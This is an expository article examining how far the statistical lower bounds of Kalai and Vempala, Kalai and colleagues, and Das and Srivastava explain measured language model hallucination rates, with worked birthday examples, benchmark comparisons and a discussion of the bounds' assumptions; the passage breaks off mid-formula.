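# How much of observed language model hallucination the statistical lower bounds explain

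## What the lower bounds say

A language model writes text by estimating, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The text usually reads well, but some of it is false, such as an article that nobody wrote, a wrong date of birth, or a court case that never took place. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations.

Two papers give a statistical reason for some of these errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model whose probabilities agree, on average, with its training text must hallucinate at or above a certain rate, which can be estimated by counting the facts that occur exactly once in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. Each result sets a floor, the minimum hallucination rate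 guaranteed under its assumptions. A real model's rate can be far above the floor, and the difference is called the excess. The share of measured errors that the floor accounts for depends on the assumptions and on the size of a few terms subtracted in the bounds.

### Base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that do come next. The bounds are mainly about base models, which have had only this training. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document, so the model also defines a probability distribution over texts, and one can draw new texts from it. Post-training then turns a base model into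 an assistant, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. One of its usual aims is to reduce hallucination.

A program can predict text well and still write false statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with an invented sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a program that writes whole sentences of this type, each with a plausible person, dish and place, will nearly always write something false, even though each word was a reasonable prediction.

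The lower bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule lets one infer from other facts. Examples are a stranger's birthday, or what someone ate and where. Arithmetic is systematic, so a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Spelling also follows patterns. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts.

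### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass measures the arbitrary facts that the training data left out. It is the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution, the imagined source from which the training text was sampled, is not in the training data. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, illustrate it with vocabulary: any sample of English text lacks some English words, and the missing mass is the total probability of those words.

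Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, since it concerns items that are not in the sample. A simple estimate is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the sample size. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

In an example with ten documents, each document gives one person's birthday. Four give Ada's, three give Ben's, and one each gives Chloe's, Dev's and Elif's. Three of the ten documents contain a fact that occurs only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3/10, meaning an eleventh document has roughly a 30% chance of giving a new person's birthday.

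*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. Suppose we hold back one of the ten documents and check whether the other nine contain its fact. They do if the document is about Ada or Ben, but not if it is about Chloe, Dev or Elif. Doing this for each document in turn gives a new fact three times out of ten, and each trial imitates the arrival of a fresh document. The procedure estimates the missing mass after nine documents rather than ten, but the difference is negligible in a large sample. The gap between the estimate and the true missing mass shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the distribution.

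The singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The denominator is the number of documents, not people, so the singleton rate in the example above is 30%, even though three of the five people (60%) have a birthday that occurs once.

### Calibration

The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days when she forecasts 80%, and so on. This is a modest standard, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning also meets it, even though her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

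Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated statements. By their definition, a model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability have that probability, on average, in the training distribution. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to each of 1,000 birthday statements, which together make up 10% of its output. It is calibrated on that group if the same statements also make up 10% of the training distribution, even if their individual probabilities differ. Ten of the statements could be true and make up 1% of the training distribution each, while the other 990 are false and never occur in it. The model would still be calibrated on the group, but 99% of the statements it generated from the group would be false.

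The definition applies to statements rather than tokens because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Token-level calibration also shows little about whether a model's statements are true. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated at the token level, and hallucination was hardly a problem because most of their output was gibberish.

A real model will not meet the standard exactly, so the bound includes a measure of how far it falls short. Kalai and Vempala sort statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, then average the training distribution within each bin. Miscalibration is the largest difference between the probabilities that this averaged distribution and the model give to the same set of statements, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

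### The 2024 bound

The setting is deliberately kind to the model. Training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The model then writes documents with no prompt at all. With a probability of at least 99% over the training data, and for any learning algorithm whatever, Kalai and Vempala show that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 6.2/√n

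where n is the number of training documents. The third term is small when false statements of the relevant type vastly outnumber true ones. The last term allows for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate. Both constants reflect the 99% confidence level, and at 90% the 300 would fall to 30.

The argument behind the formula starts from the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is absent from the training data. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to unseen statements as a class. It can shift only a little of this probability onto seen statements that share a bin with unseen ones, because seen statements are relatively few. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and because the facts are arbitrary, the model cannot use the training data to identify the few true ones. Almost all the probability it gives to unseen statements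 therefore goes to false ones. Replacing the missing mass with its estimate, the singleton rate, gives the bound.

A model could avoid stating falsehoods by repeating only facts from its training data. But it would then give no probability to a class of statements that should receive the whole missing mass, so its miscalibration would be at least about that large. Rearranging the inequality shows that the hallucination rate and miscalibration must add up to at least the singleton rate minus the two small terms, so either can be zero if the other is large enough.

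The result also applies separately to each type of fact, with its own singleton rate, though the small terms grow slightly with the number of types. If half of all posts about people's lunches occurred only once, to use Kalai and Vempala's example, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of its statements about lunches. References to published articles should have a low singleton rate, because authors and indexes repeat them, so the lower bound for invented references should be low too. Invented references were nevertheless among the most notorious hallucinations when the paper was written, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible instead.

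### Adding prompts and abstentions

People mostly use language models by asking them things, and a model can reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both features to the 2024 setting. Each prompt c (a question such as "When is this person's birthday?") has a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The correct answer is chosen at random, independently for each prompt, to represent an arbitrary fact. Each training example pairs a prompt with either the correct answer or an abstention. The prompt distribution (how often each question occurs) is the same in training and in use. Abstaining never counts as an error.

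A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, leaving out abstentions, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is its smallest value over all prompts. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid replies to each prompt, the correct answer and the abstention. The next term accounts for sampling error, and ln is the natural logarithm.

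The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, 1/min|E_c|, while the 2024 measure covers the whole range of probabilities. It compares how often replies that the model rates above this threshold occur in the model's own output and in the training distribution, and δ is the difference between the two shares. Keeping δ small is easier than being calibrated in the 2024 sense, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

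*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reaches the bound by a new route, through classification. It treats the language model as a classifier that labels a reply "valid" if its probability is above the threshold just given, and "invalid" otherwise. The classifier is tested on a mixture of half correct prompt-and-answer pairs from the training distribution and half wrong answers picked at random. The paper proves that the hallucination rate is at least twice the classifier's error rate on this test, minus δ and a term for the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones. If the training data never gave a person's birthday, the classifier has no basis for accepting the true date and rejecting the other 364, so it makes errors. If it rejects every date for such people, its errors all fall in the correct half of the test and add up to half of the missing mass, so doubling them gives the full missing mass.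 In a talk with the same title, Vempala (2025) summarized the result by saying that a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate.

The classification theorem is more general than the result about arbitrary facts because it also covers errors from models too weak to represent a pattern. For example, a trigram model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" when the pronoun that determines the answer is outside its context. These errors don't depend on the singleton rate.

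The bounds still allow a model that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its replies would differ greatly from the training distribution, and δ would be large. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain.

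### Birthdays, with numbers

Birthdays are the running example in the 2025 paper. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A birthday in a fixed format has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ is 0, the lower bound depends on the number of training examples.

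| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | Term for wrong answers | Sampling term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.329 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.193 |

With a million examples, the theorem guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 8%, and with a hundred million, at least about 18%. Below roughly 330,000 examples it guarantees nothing. N counts prompts paired with replies, not words in the training corpus, so a very large corpus could still hold a modest number of examples of one type. The weak guarantee at small N means only that the proof cannot exclude a lower rate, not that the model errs less there. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton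 rate, so no theorem of this kind could prove a much higher lower bound.

The 2024 formula does worse on the same birthday case. With 364 false dates for each true one, its third term is 300/364, or 0.82. That is more than four times the singleton rate, so the bound is uninformative at any sample size. The formula suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as full citations or what somebody ate for lunch. The later theorem is an improvement for birthdays, even though its sampling term at a million examples is about nineteen times as large.

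The 20% figure is hypothetical. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but they did not count birthdays in any corpus. The figure of half of all posts about lunches in the 2024 paper is also hypothetical. The sentence about birthdays also omits the subtracted terms and uses a share of facts, whereas the theorem uses a share of training examples. As the ten-document example showed, the share of facts can be twice the share of training examples.

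### The premises

Both papers set out their idealisations openly. Some of these do the conclusion little harm. Real training data contain errors, for instance, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to raise the hallucination rate above their bound. Kalai and Vempala are more guarded about the idealised setting as a whole, and allow that the messiness of the real world might lower the minimum. Five premises matter most:

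- Unseen facts cannot be guessed. The 2024 theorem requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data. A relaxed version tolerates some differences at the price of a larger subtracted term, and that term becomes prohibitive for people with predictable habits, such as those who eat the same lunch in the same place every day.
- False answers far outnumber true ones. This holds for dates and citations. It fails for yes-or-no questions, where there is one wrong answer and the term 2/min|E_c| alone equals 2.
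- The questions people ask follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it fails.
- Each document or answer contains at most one fact, and in the 2025 version each fact has only one wording. Kalai and Vempala concede that several facts in a document might make a model less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bounds would not apply.
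- The model is calibrated. Any departure comes straight off the floor, and post-training, which every commercial assistant has been through, can change calibration a great deal.

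## The difference between a floor and an explanation

Published hallucination rates for recent models run from under 1% to 86%. Much of that range comes from what testers count as one error and what they divide the errors by, though the models also differ. A floor can explain a measured rate only if both use the same definition of an error and the same denominator.

### What the published rates count

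OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, describes a test on thousands of prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the responses. AIgazine reports that about 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. According to CCStartup (2026), the 5.8% figure is for the model with web browsing, and the figure without browsing is 10.9%.

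Other tests ask short questions with one right answer and report wrong answers as a share of all questions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 12 languages on ECLeKTic, a Google set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, gives an error rate of 12.1%. Rates are higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for four leading models of 2025, which imply that the models answered between 28% and 47% of the questions wrong.

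The 86% is the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the AA-Omniscience test. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, defines this rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, which leaves out correct answers. Zieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, compares the 86% with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of the questions correctly, according to John (2026), in *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7*. Since 86% of the remaining 43% is 37%, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrong and declined about 6%.

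A model can score very well on this measure without knowing much. In one Artificial Analysis listing, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, so it must have declined about 99 of every 100 questions it did not get right. In a later listing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The measure leaves out correct answers, so Argon was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions.

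The theorems don't apply directly to any of these figures. The 2025 theorem concerns the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are false when a model receives prompts in the same proportions as in its training data and each reply states one fact. Error rates per question come closest, but the testers chose the questions, and every model named here has been post-trained. The GPT-5.2 figures come from long replies with many claims, and for some of those figures the model had search results. An error rate below the singleton rate wouldn't refute the theorem either, because a model that declines most questions about obscure facts can have a large δ, which lowers its floor, possibly to zero.

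### Three separate claims

The claim that missing facts explain hallucination can mean three things. The first is that the bound holds, so a model that satisfies the premises can't have a hallucination rate below the floor. A proof can establish this. The second is that the floor is close to the observed rate. Checking this requires measuring the singleton rate, the miscalibration and the error rate for the same type of fact. The third is that the errors would vanish if the facts had appeared repeatedly in the training data. This is a causal claim, and the best evidence for it would be an experiment that changes how often facts occur in that data.

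The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose every birthday question in the training data has a date as its answer, and the missing mass is 20%. A model declines every question about a birthday it has never seen. It has also lost a quarter of the birthdays it did see, which make up another 20% of the questions. For those, it spreads its guesses almost evenly over the calendar, giving the true date only slightly more probability than any other. The model is wrong about 20% of the time, which matches the singleton rate.

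This model also passes the theorem's calibration test, which compares the model's output with the training distribution only on the total share of replies to which the model assigns a probability above 1/364. Remembered birthdays make up 60% of both. Refusals add 20% in the model's output, and the true dates that the model has lost add another 20% in the training distribution, because the model still rates them just above the threshold. Both totals are about 80%, so δ is close to zero. With a large enough sample the floor is also close to 20%, yet every error concerns a fact that was in the training data. The model would fail a stricter test that compared the shares at every threshold.

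A match between the singleton rate and the error rate isn't enough to show where the errors come from. That also requires checking which questions the model got wrong.

### Calibration sets no ceiling

A calibrated model can hallucinate far more often than the floor requires. Kalai and Vempala note that the uniform distribution, which gives every statement the same probability, is always calibrated. In the birthday case, a uniform model spreads its probability evenly over all pairs of a person and a date. It is calibrated because the one probability it gives every statement equals the average probability of those statements in the training distribution. It is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, and would be just as wrong if the training data repeated every birthday a thousand times.

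Kalai and colleagues make the same observation about δ, which is zero for a uniform model that has learned nothing about the language. When asked for a birthday, the uniform model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold, so no reply counts as highly rated and both shares are zero.

If this model rejects every date, it misclassifies all the correct answers, which make up half of the test, so its classification error is 1/2. The classification theorem doubles that and subtracts 2/364, which gives a minimum hallucination rate of 99.5%. This is close to the true rate because the theorem takes the model's own classification errors as its input. It shows that models that classify badly also generate badly, whatever the cause. Only the version based on the singleton rate connects the errors to gaps in the training data, and here that version could give 20% or 0%.

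A much better model can also be calibrated. It repeats the facts it has seen and guesses only to cover the missing mass. In the earlier example of ten documents, the singleton rate was 30%. The program Kalai and Vempala describe would spread 30% of its probability evenly over unseen pairs of a person and a date, and divide the other 70% equally among the five known birthdays. Ada's birthday would get 14%, although four of the ten documents gave it. Their definition of calibration allows this because only the average over the group has to match. The program's hallucination rate is never above the singleton rate, and with 99% confidence its miscalibration is at most about 7.3/√n. That is less than one percentage point for a million documents. For ten documents the bound exceeds 100%, so the example only shows how the program works.

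The program was constructed for a proof. Kalai and Vempala say it is neither efficient nor a good language model, and it would write the same five birthdays over and over. But one of the two calibrated models has a hallucination rate of 99.7% and the other has a rate of about the singleton rate, so we can't determine from calibration alone where a real model falls between them.

### Why no higher general floor exists

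Kalai and Vempala include the program to show that no better proof could give a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general. The program works for any distribution of facts, so even extra assumptions about the world would not raise the minimum. A proof of a substantially higher minimum would have to rule the program out, for example by limiting the size or design of the model.

The second half of the 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts does the same for models that answer questions. The construction is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026. The model memorises every answer in the training data and abstains on each question as often as the training distribution does. When it doesn't abstain, it gives the memorised answer if it has one, and otherwise picks one of the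 possible answers at random.

This model is exactly calibrated. On a question it has never seen answered, all dates have the same probability, so either every date is above a given threshold or none is. In both cases the dates above the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution, and δ is zero at every threshold. Its errors all come from random guesses, which are right once in 365 times. With a probability of at least 99%,

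hallucination rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the floor for calibrated models and the guaranteed maximum for this particular model are as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Floor for any calibrated model | Maximum for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|
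| 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The gap is wide at a million examples because the sampling term in the lower bound is large. At ten billion examples, the gap is less than one percentage point.

The supplement also shows why cleverer guessing doesn't help. The training data contain nothing about an unseen birthday, so the true date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates as plausible. It then rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability 100/365 on average. These add up to 1 however many dates the model accepts. Since correct and wrong answers each make up half of the test, the model's average classification error on such a person is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

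In the theorem's setting, the memorising model is perfectly calibrated and errs at about the singleton rate. If another calibrated model trained on the same data errs more often, the data did not force the extra errors. That model may have lost facts it saw, mixed them up, or guessed where it could have abstained. Unlike a neural network, the memorising model has a perfect table of every answer in its training data. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles.

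### A worked case

Suppose the floor for birthday questions is 20% and a base model gives the wrong date for 45% of them. Both numbers are hypothetical, although the second is close to GPT-5's error rate on SimpleQA, which was about 44%. The model's error rate is 25 percentage points above the floor, and the floor accounts for at most 20/45, or 44%, of the errors.

That share is sensitive to each of the inputs:

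- If 0.20 is the singleton rate and δ is 0.10, the floor is only 0.10 even before the smaller terms, and the share is 22%.
- If the model is calibrated but there are only a million training examples, the floor is 0.077 and the share is 17%.
- If 0.45 is a rate of the kind Artificial Analysis publishes, and the model answers half of the questions correctly, it is wrong on only 0.225 of all questions. A floor of 0.20 would then account for 89%.

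Errors above the floor can still involve missing facts. Suppose 40% of the questions ask for birthdays that the training data never give, and the training distribution answers half of these questions and declines the rest. The missing mass is 20%. A model that always guesses will be wrong on almost 40% of all questions, and δ is still zero, because a guess spread evenly over 365 dates gives each date a probability below the threshold. All of these errors would disappear if the training data had given the birthdays and the model had learned them. But the floor requires only half of them, since the memorising model would have declined the other half of the questions. The shortage of facts and the failure to abstain together cause the excess.

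### Leaving the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) approach the same question through the innovation rate, the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They work in the 2024 setting, without prompts. Missing mass is the corresponding probability under the training distribution, and the two can differ. For example, the uniform birthday model has an innovation rate close to 100% if the sample covers few of the possible pairs, whatever the missing mass.

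In Das and Srivastava's setting, every statement in the training data is true, so any falsehood must be new, and a model that hallucinates must also innovate. For the converse, they assume that facts are rare among possible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements, a model that innovates at all will also hallucinate with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. They call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination because each implies the other except in rare cases.

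They also prove a version for rates. With 99% confidence,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100K/|U|)

If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. Birthdays have about 364 false dates for each true one, and the formula guarantees that at least about 73% of new output is false. The expected share is about 99.7%, but the guarantee is lower because it has to allow for luck. The formula is still informative here, whereas the 2024 bound for birthdays was vacuous. The formula has no miscalibration term, so it applies to a model both before and after post-training.

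A separate bound allows for a model that favors some unseen statements over others. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false. If it puts most of the probability on one, that statement is almost certainly false too, because nothing in the training data favors it. Either way, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. This bound is tiny when there are millions of facts, so it is mainly useful for showing that the rate can't be zero.

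The link from missing mass back to innovation is much looser. Das and Srivastava show that a calibrated model must innovate whenever there is any missing mass. Their general lower bound on the innovation rate is only the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration. This bound doesn't weaken as the training data grow, unlike the version of the 2024 bound that rests on the same assumptions. The sharper lower bound, roughly the full missing mass, needs the 2024 paper's further assumption that unseen statements are equally probable on average.

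The excess therefore arises in the loose step from missing mass to innovation. In the worked case, a hallucination rate of 0.45 implies an innovation rate of at least 0.45, while the missing mass requires only about 0.20. The remaining 0.25 is probability that the model gives to new statements when it could have repeated known facts or declined to answer. Explaining it requires finding out why models produce statements outside their training data more often than they must. Possible causes, none of which the singleton rate measures, include limited capacity, facts that a model stores but can't retrieve, and training that rewards guessing.

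The evidence that innovation tracks hallucination comes from very simple programs. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on a table of 10,000 invented people with their birthdays, degrees and jobs. The innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal, as one would expect when the data have no pattern to learn. They then used 2,350 short customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts judged not to be possible reviews. But a text that doesn't read like a review is very different from a plausible false statement, so the experiment is weak evidence about hallucination in the usual sense. Das and Srivastava write that it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

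The measure is also hard to apply to such models because the framework defines a true statement as one that the source of the training data could have produced. A modern model routinely writes true sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, such as the sum of two large numbers or a new wording of a known fact. The result carries over only to arbitrary facts, and only if paraphrases count as the same statement. As a partial remedy, Das and Srivastava counted a text as new only if its meaning differed enough from that of every training text, and they found a similar pattern.

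They suggest that search could fit the framework too, by treating the documents a system can retrieve as part of its training data. The system would still hallucinate whenever it went beyond this larger collection. That would be consistent with the results for GPT-5.2, where browsing cut the share of responses with errors from 10.9% to 5.8%.

### What the theorems' authors claim

Kalai and Vempala write that they "only study one statistical source of hallucination" and that models may hallucinate for many other reasons. They also say their result does not prove that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it at the cost of calibration. They do claim that the singleton rate may help explain how hallucination rates should differ between types of facts.

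The *Nature* paper makes broader claims in places. Its abstract describes errors on facts without repeated support in the training data as unavoidable, which is true of calibrated base models but not of models in general. Kalai and colleagues present the analysis as "an organizing lens" for several kinds of error. They treat poor models as a separate cause, and they say that assistants should be poorly calibrated after post-training, since they should not hallucinate. They call the bound uninformative for country capitals, which occur many times in training data. They also argue that invented references do not contradict the bound, because a lower bound permits any higher rate. That is correct, but it also means that the theorem neither rules out nor explains a high error rate on a type of fact with few singletons.

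Kalai and colleagues use their boldest wording in OpenAI's summary for general readers, where they write that "we understand the statistical mechanisms through which hallucinations arise". The theorems support this for one mechanism, guessing at arbitrary facts that the training data left out, but they don't show how much of any model's error rate it produces. Other factors can matter a lot. In the SimpleQA results from the same summary, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 24% and 22% of the questions correctly, but o4-mini was wrong on 75% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, mainly because the newer model declined 52% of the questions and o4-mini declined 1%.

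## Whether unseen facts can be guessed and false answers outnumber true ones

A calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and the lower bound on hallucination follows only if nearly all of those statements are false. The proofs therefore need two assumptions. The first, which Kalai and Vempala call sparsity, is that false statements of the relevant type far outnumber true ones. Without it, random guessing could often be right, as it is for half of all yes-or-no questions. The second, regularity, is that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true. A model that could identify the few true statements would not err, however many false ones there were.

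### How many wrong answers there are

At 99% confidence, the 2024 bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The 2025 bound subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. A hallucination rate cannot exceed 1, so subtracting 1 or more always removes the guarantee. When the singleton rate is 0.20, subtracting 0.20 is enough to remove it.

| Type of question | Wrong answers per correct one | Subtracted in 2024 | Subtracted in 2025 |
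|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 300 | 2 |
| Four options | 3 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Birthday | 364 | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| Date of birth within a given century | 36,524 | 0.008 | 0.00005 |
| Lunch (100 dishes, 1,000 places) | 99,999 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |

The two columns differ so much mainly because the proofs account for chance differently. Kalai and Vempala first bound the average amount by which a model could fall below the floor, then turn this average into a 99% guarantee with Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. That step multiplies a small ratio by a large number. At 90% confidence the subtraction for birthdays is only 0.08, and a calibrated model trained on a million documents with a singleton rate of 0.20 would have a floor of about 0.11. The 2025 theorem treats the correct answers as independent random draws,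 so chance variation averages out over many people and the subtraction stays small.

The 2025 bound uses the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question in the set. Adding a single yes-or-no question to a million birthday questions reduces that number from 364 to 1 and makes the bound uninformative for all of them. The theorem is therefore useful only for one type of question at a time.

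### Yes-or-no questions

A sharper proof would not make the 2025 bound informative for yes-or-no questions, because its calibration test does not work on them. These questions have only one wrong answer, so the test's threshold is 1, and no reply can have a probability above 1. δ is therefore zero for every model, including one that replies "I don't know" to everything and never errs.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for pure multiple choice, where each question has exactly one correct answer and abstaining is not an option. It states that

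hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where C is the smallest number of choices for any question. The last factor, opt, is the lowest error rate on the earlier classification test that any classifier built from the given family of models can reach, whatever the models' parameters and whatever the threshold. If the best such classifier misjudges 10% of the test, the hallucination rate is at least 10% with two choices, 15% with four and almost 20% with 365. There is no miscalibration term.

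Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to a trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". The model gives "her mind" the same probability whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it is wrong half the time on average. The theorem gives the same figure, since opt is 1/2 and C is 2.

This theorem doesn't replace the lower bound based on the singleton rate, because opt depends on what a type of model can represent, not on which facts the training data contain. A large enough neural network can represent any table of answers, so some setting of its parameters answers every question correctly, including questions the training data never answered. Opt is then zero, and the theorem gives no positive lower bound on errors about missing facts.

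If the training data carry no information about a yes-or-no fact and the model must answer, it will be wrong half of the time however it was trained. Its expected error rate is then at least half of the missing mass, or 0.10 for a missing mass of 0.20, though a model that may decline to answer can do better. The memorising model from the previous section comes close to this minimum, because with two possible answers its error rate is guaranteed to be at most half of the singleton rate plus the sampling term.

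The same gap in the data can produce very different error rates, depending on the question. Suppose the data never give Chloe's birthday. A model that guesses the date will be wrong 364 times in 365. If it guesses which half of the year she was born in, it will be wrong about half the time. If the question is whether her birthday is 4 April, a model that always answers "no" will be wrong only once in 365 times. A singleton rate can therefore approximate an error rate only for open questions with many possible answers.

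### Lunches, birthdays and habits

Regularity requires that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in the source distribution. Facts need not be equally common. In one regular world that Kalai and Vempala describe, facts are chosen and ranked at random, and a fact's frequency falls steadily with its rank. A few facts fill much of the text and many others rarely appear, but nothing in a sample indicates which unseen fact will appear next.

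Real facts constrain one another, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. In an r-regular world, no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and none has an expected frequency more than r times the average. Perfect regularity is the case r = 1. Under r-regularity, the amount subtracted in the 2024 bound rises from 300 to 300 × r times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. If only the limit on the probability of being true holds, that amount also grows in proportion to the number of documents. With a million documents, falsehoods would have to outnumber facts by more than 300 million to one before the bound guaranteed anything.

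Kalai and Vempala illustrate the relaxed version with lunches. Each person eats one random dish at one random place each day. Someone who had soup at a café on Monday had no other lunch that day, so each lunch in the data rules out many unseen statements. If the data include half of all lunches, a statement about one of the missing lunches is about twice as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and r is about 2. The worst case is a data set that includes every lunch except one, where r is as large as the number of people times the number of dates.

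The same is true of birthdays, because knowing Ada's birthday rules out the 364 other dates for her. If the training data cover half of the people, r is about 2 and the 2024 subtraction for birthdays is about 1.65 instead of 0.82. With r = 2, the formula that Das and Srivastava derived from the innovation rate guarantees that at least about 45% of a model's new birthday statements are false, down from 73%. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by treating each person as a separate question with one correct answer.

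Predictable habits weaken the bound far more. Suppose a woman eats the same lunch in the same place every day and the data mention it several times. A statement about her lunch next Thursday is unseen but almost certainly true, while the average unseen statement has a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000. Here r is close to 100,000 and the subtraction is close to 300. In the proof, the subtraction at 99% confidence is at least 150 times the chance that the likeliest unseen statement is true, so even a much weaker habit, one that gives a single statement a chance of 1 in 150, is enough to reduce the bound to zero. The subtraction is this large because the proof has to cover every possible model, including one that puts all of its new output on that statement.

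Kalai and Vempala exclude statements about people whose meals are predictable, so the lower bound applies only to statements about everyone else. They accept that models might hallucinate less if there were many such people, because a learning algorithm could learn the patterns.

### When some guesses are right

The training data make many statements likely without settling them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, build a theory around such statements because they think scientific discoveries are found among them. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so a model that makes one draws on the missing mass, just as a model that hallucinates does. Under the theory's sparsity and regularity assumptions, the probability that an unseen statement is true is at most about the ratio of facts to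 falsehoods, so no learning algorithm could make discoveries at more than a negligible rate. Yet the language models they trained on materials data produced correct chemical formulas that were not in the training set.

Their theory divides all statements into three groups. The first contains the statements in the training data. The second, the frontier, contains statements whose probability of being true, given the training data, lies between two constants α and β, both above 0 and below 1. The remaining statements are arbitrary, and regularity still holds for them.

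On the frontier, discoveries and hallucinations come at a fixed exchange rate:

expected discoveries ÷ expected hallucinations = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

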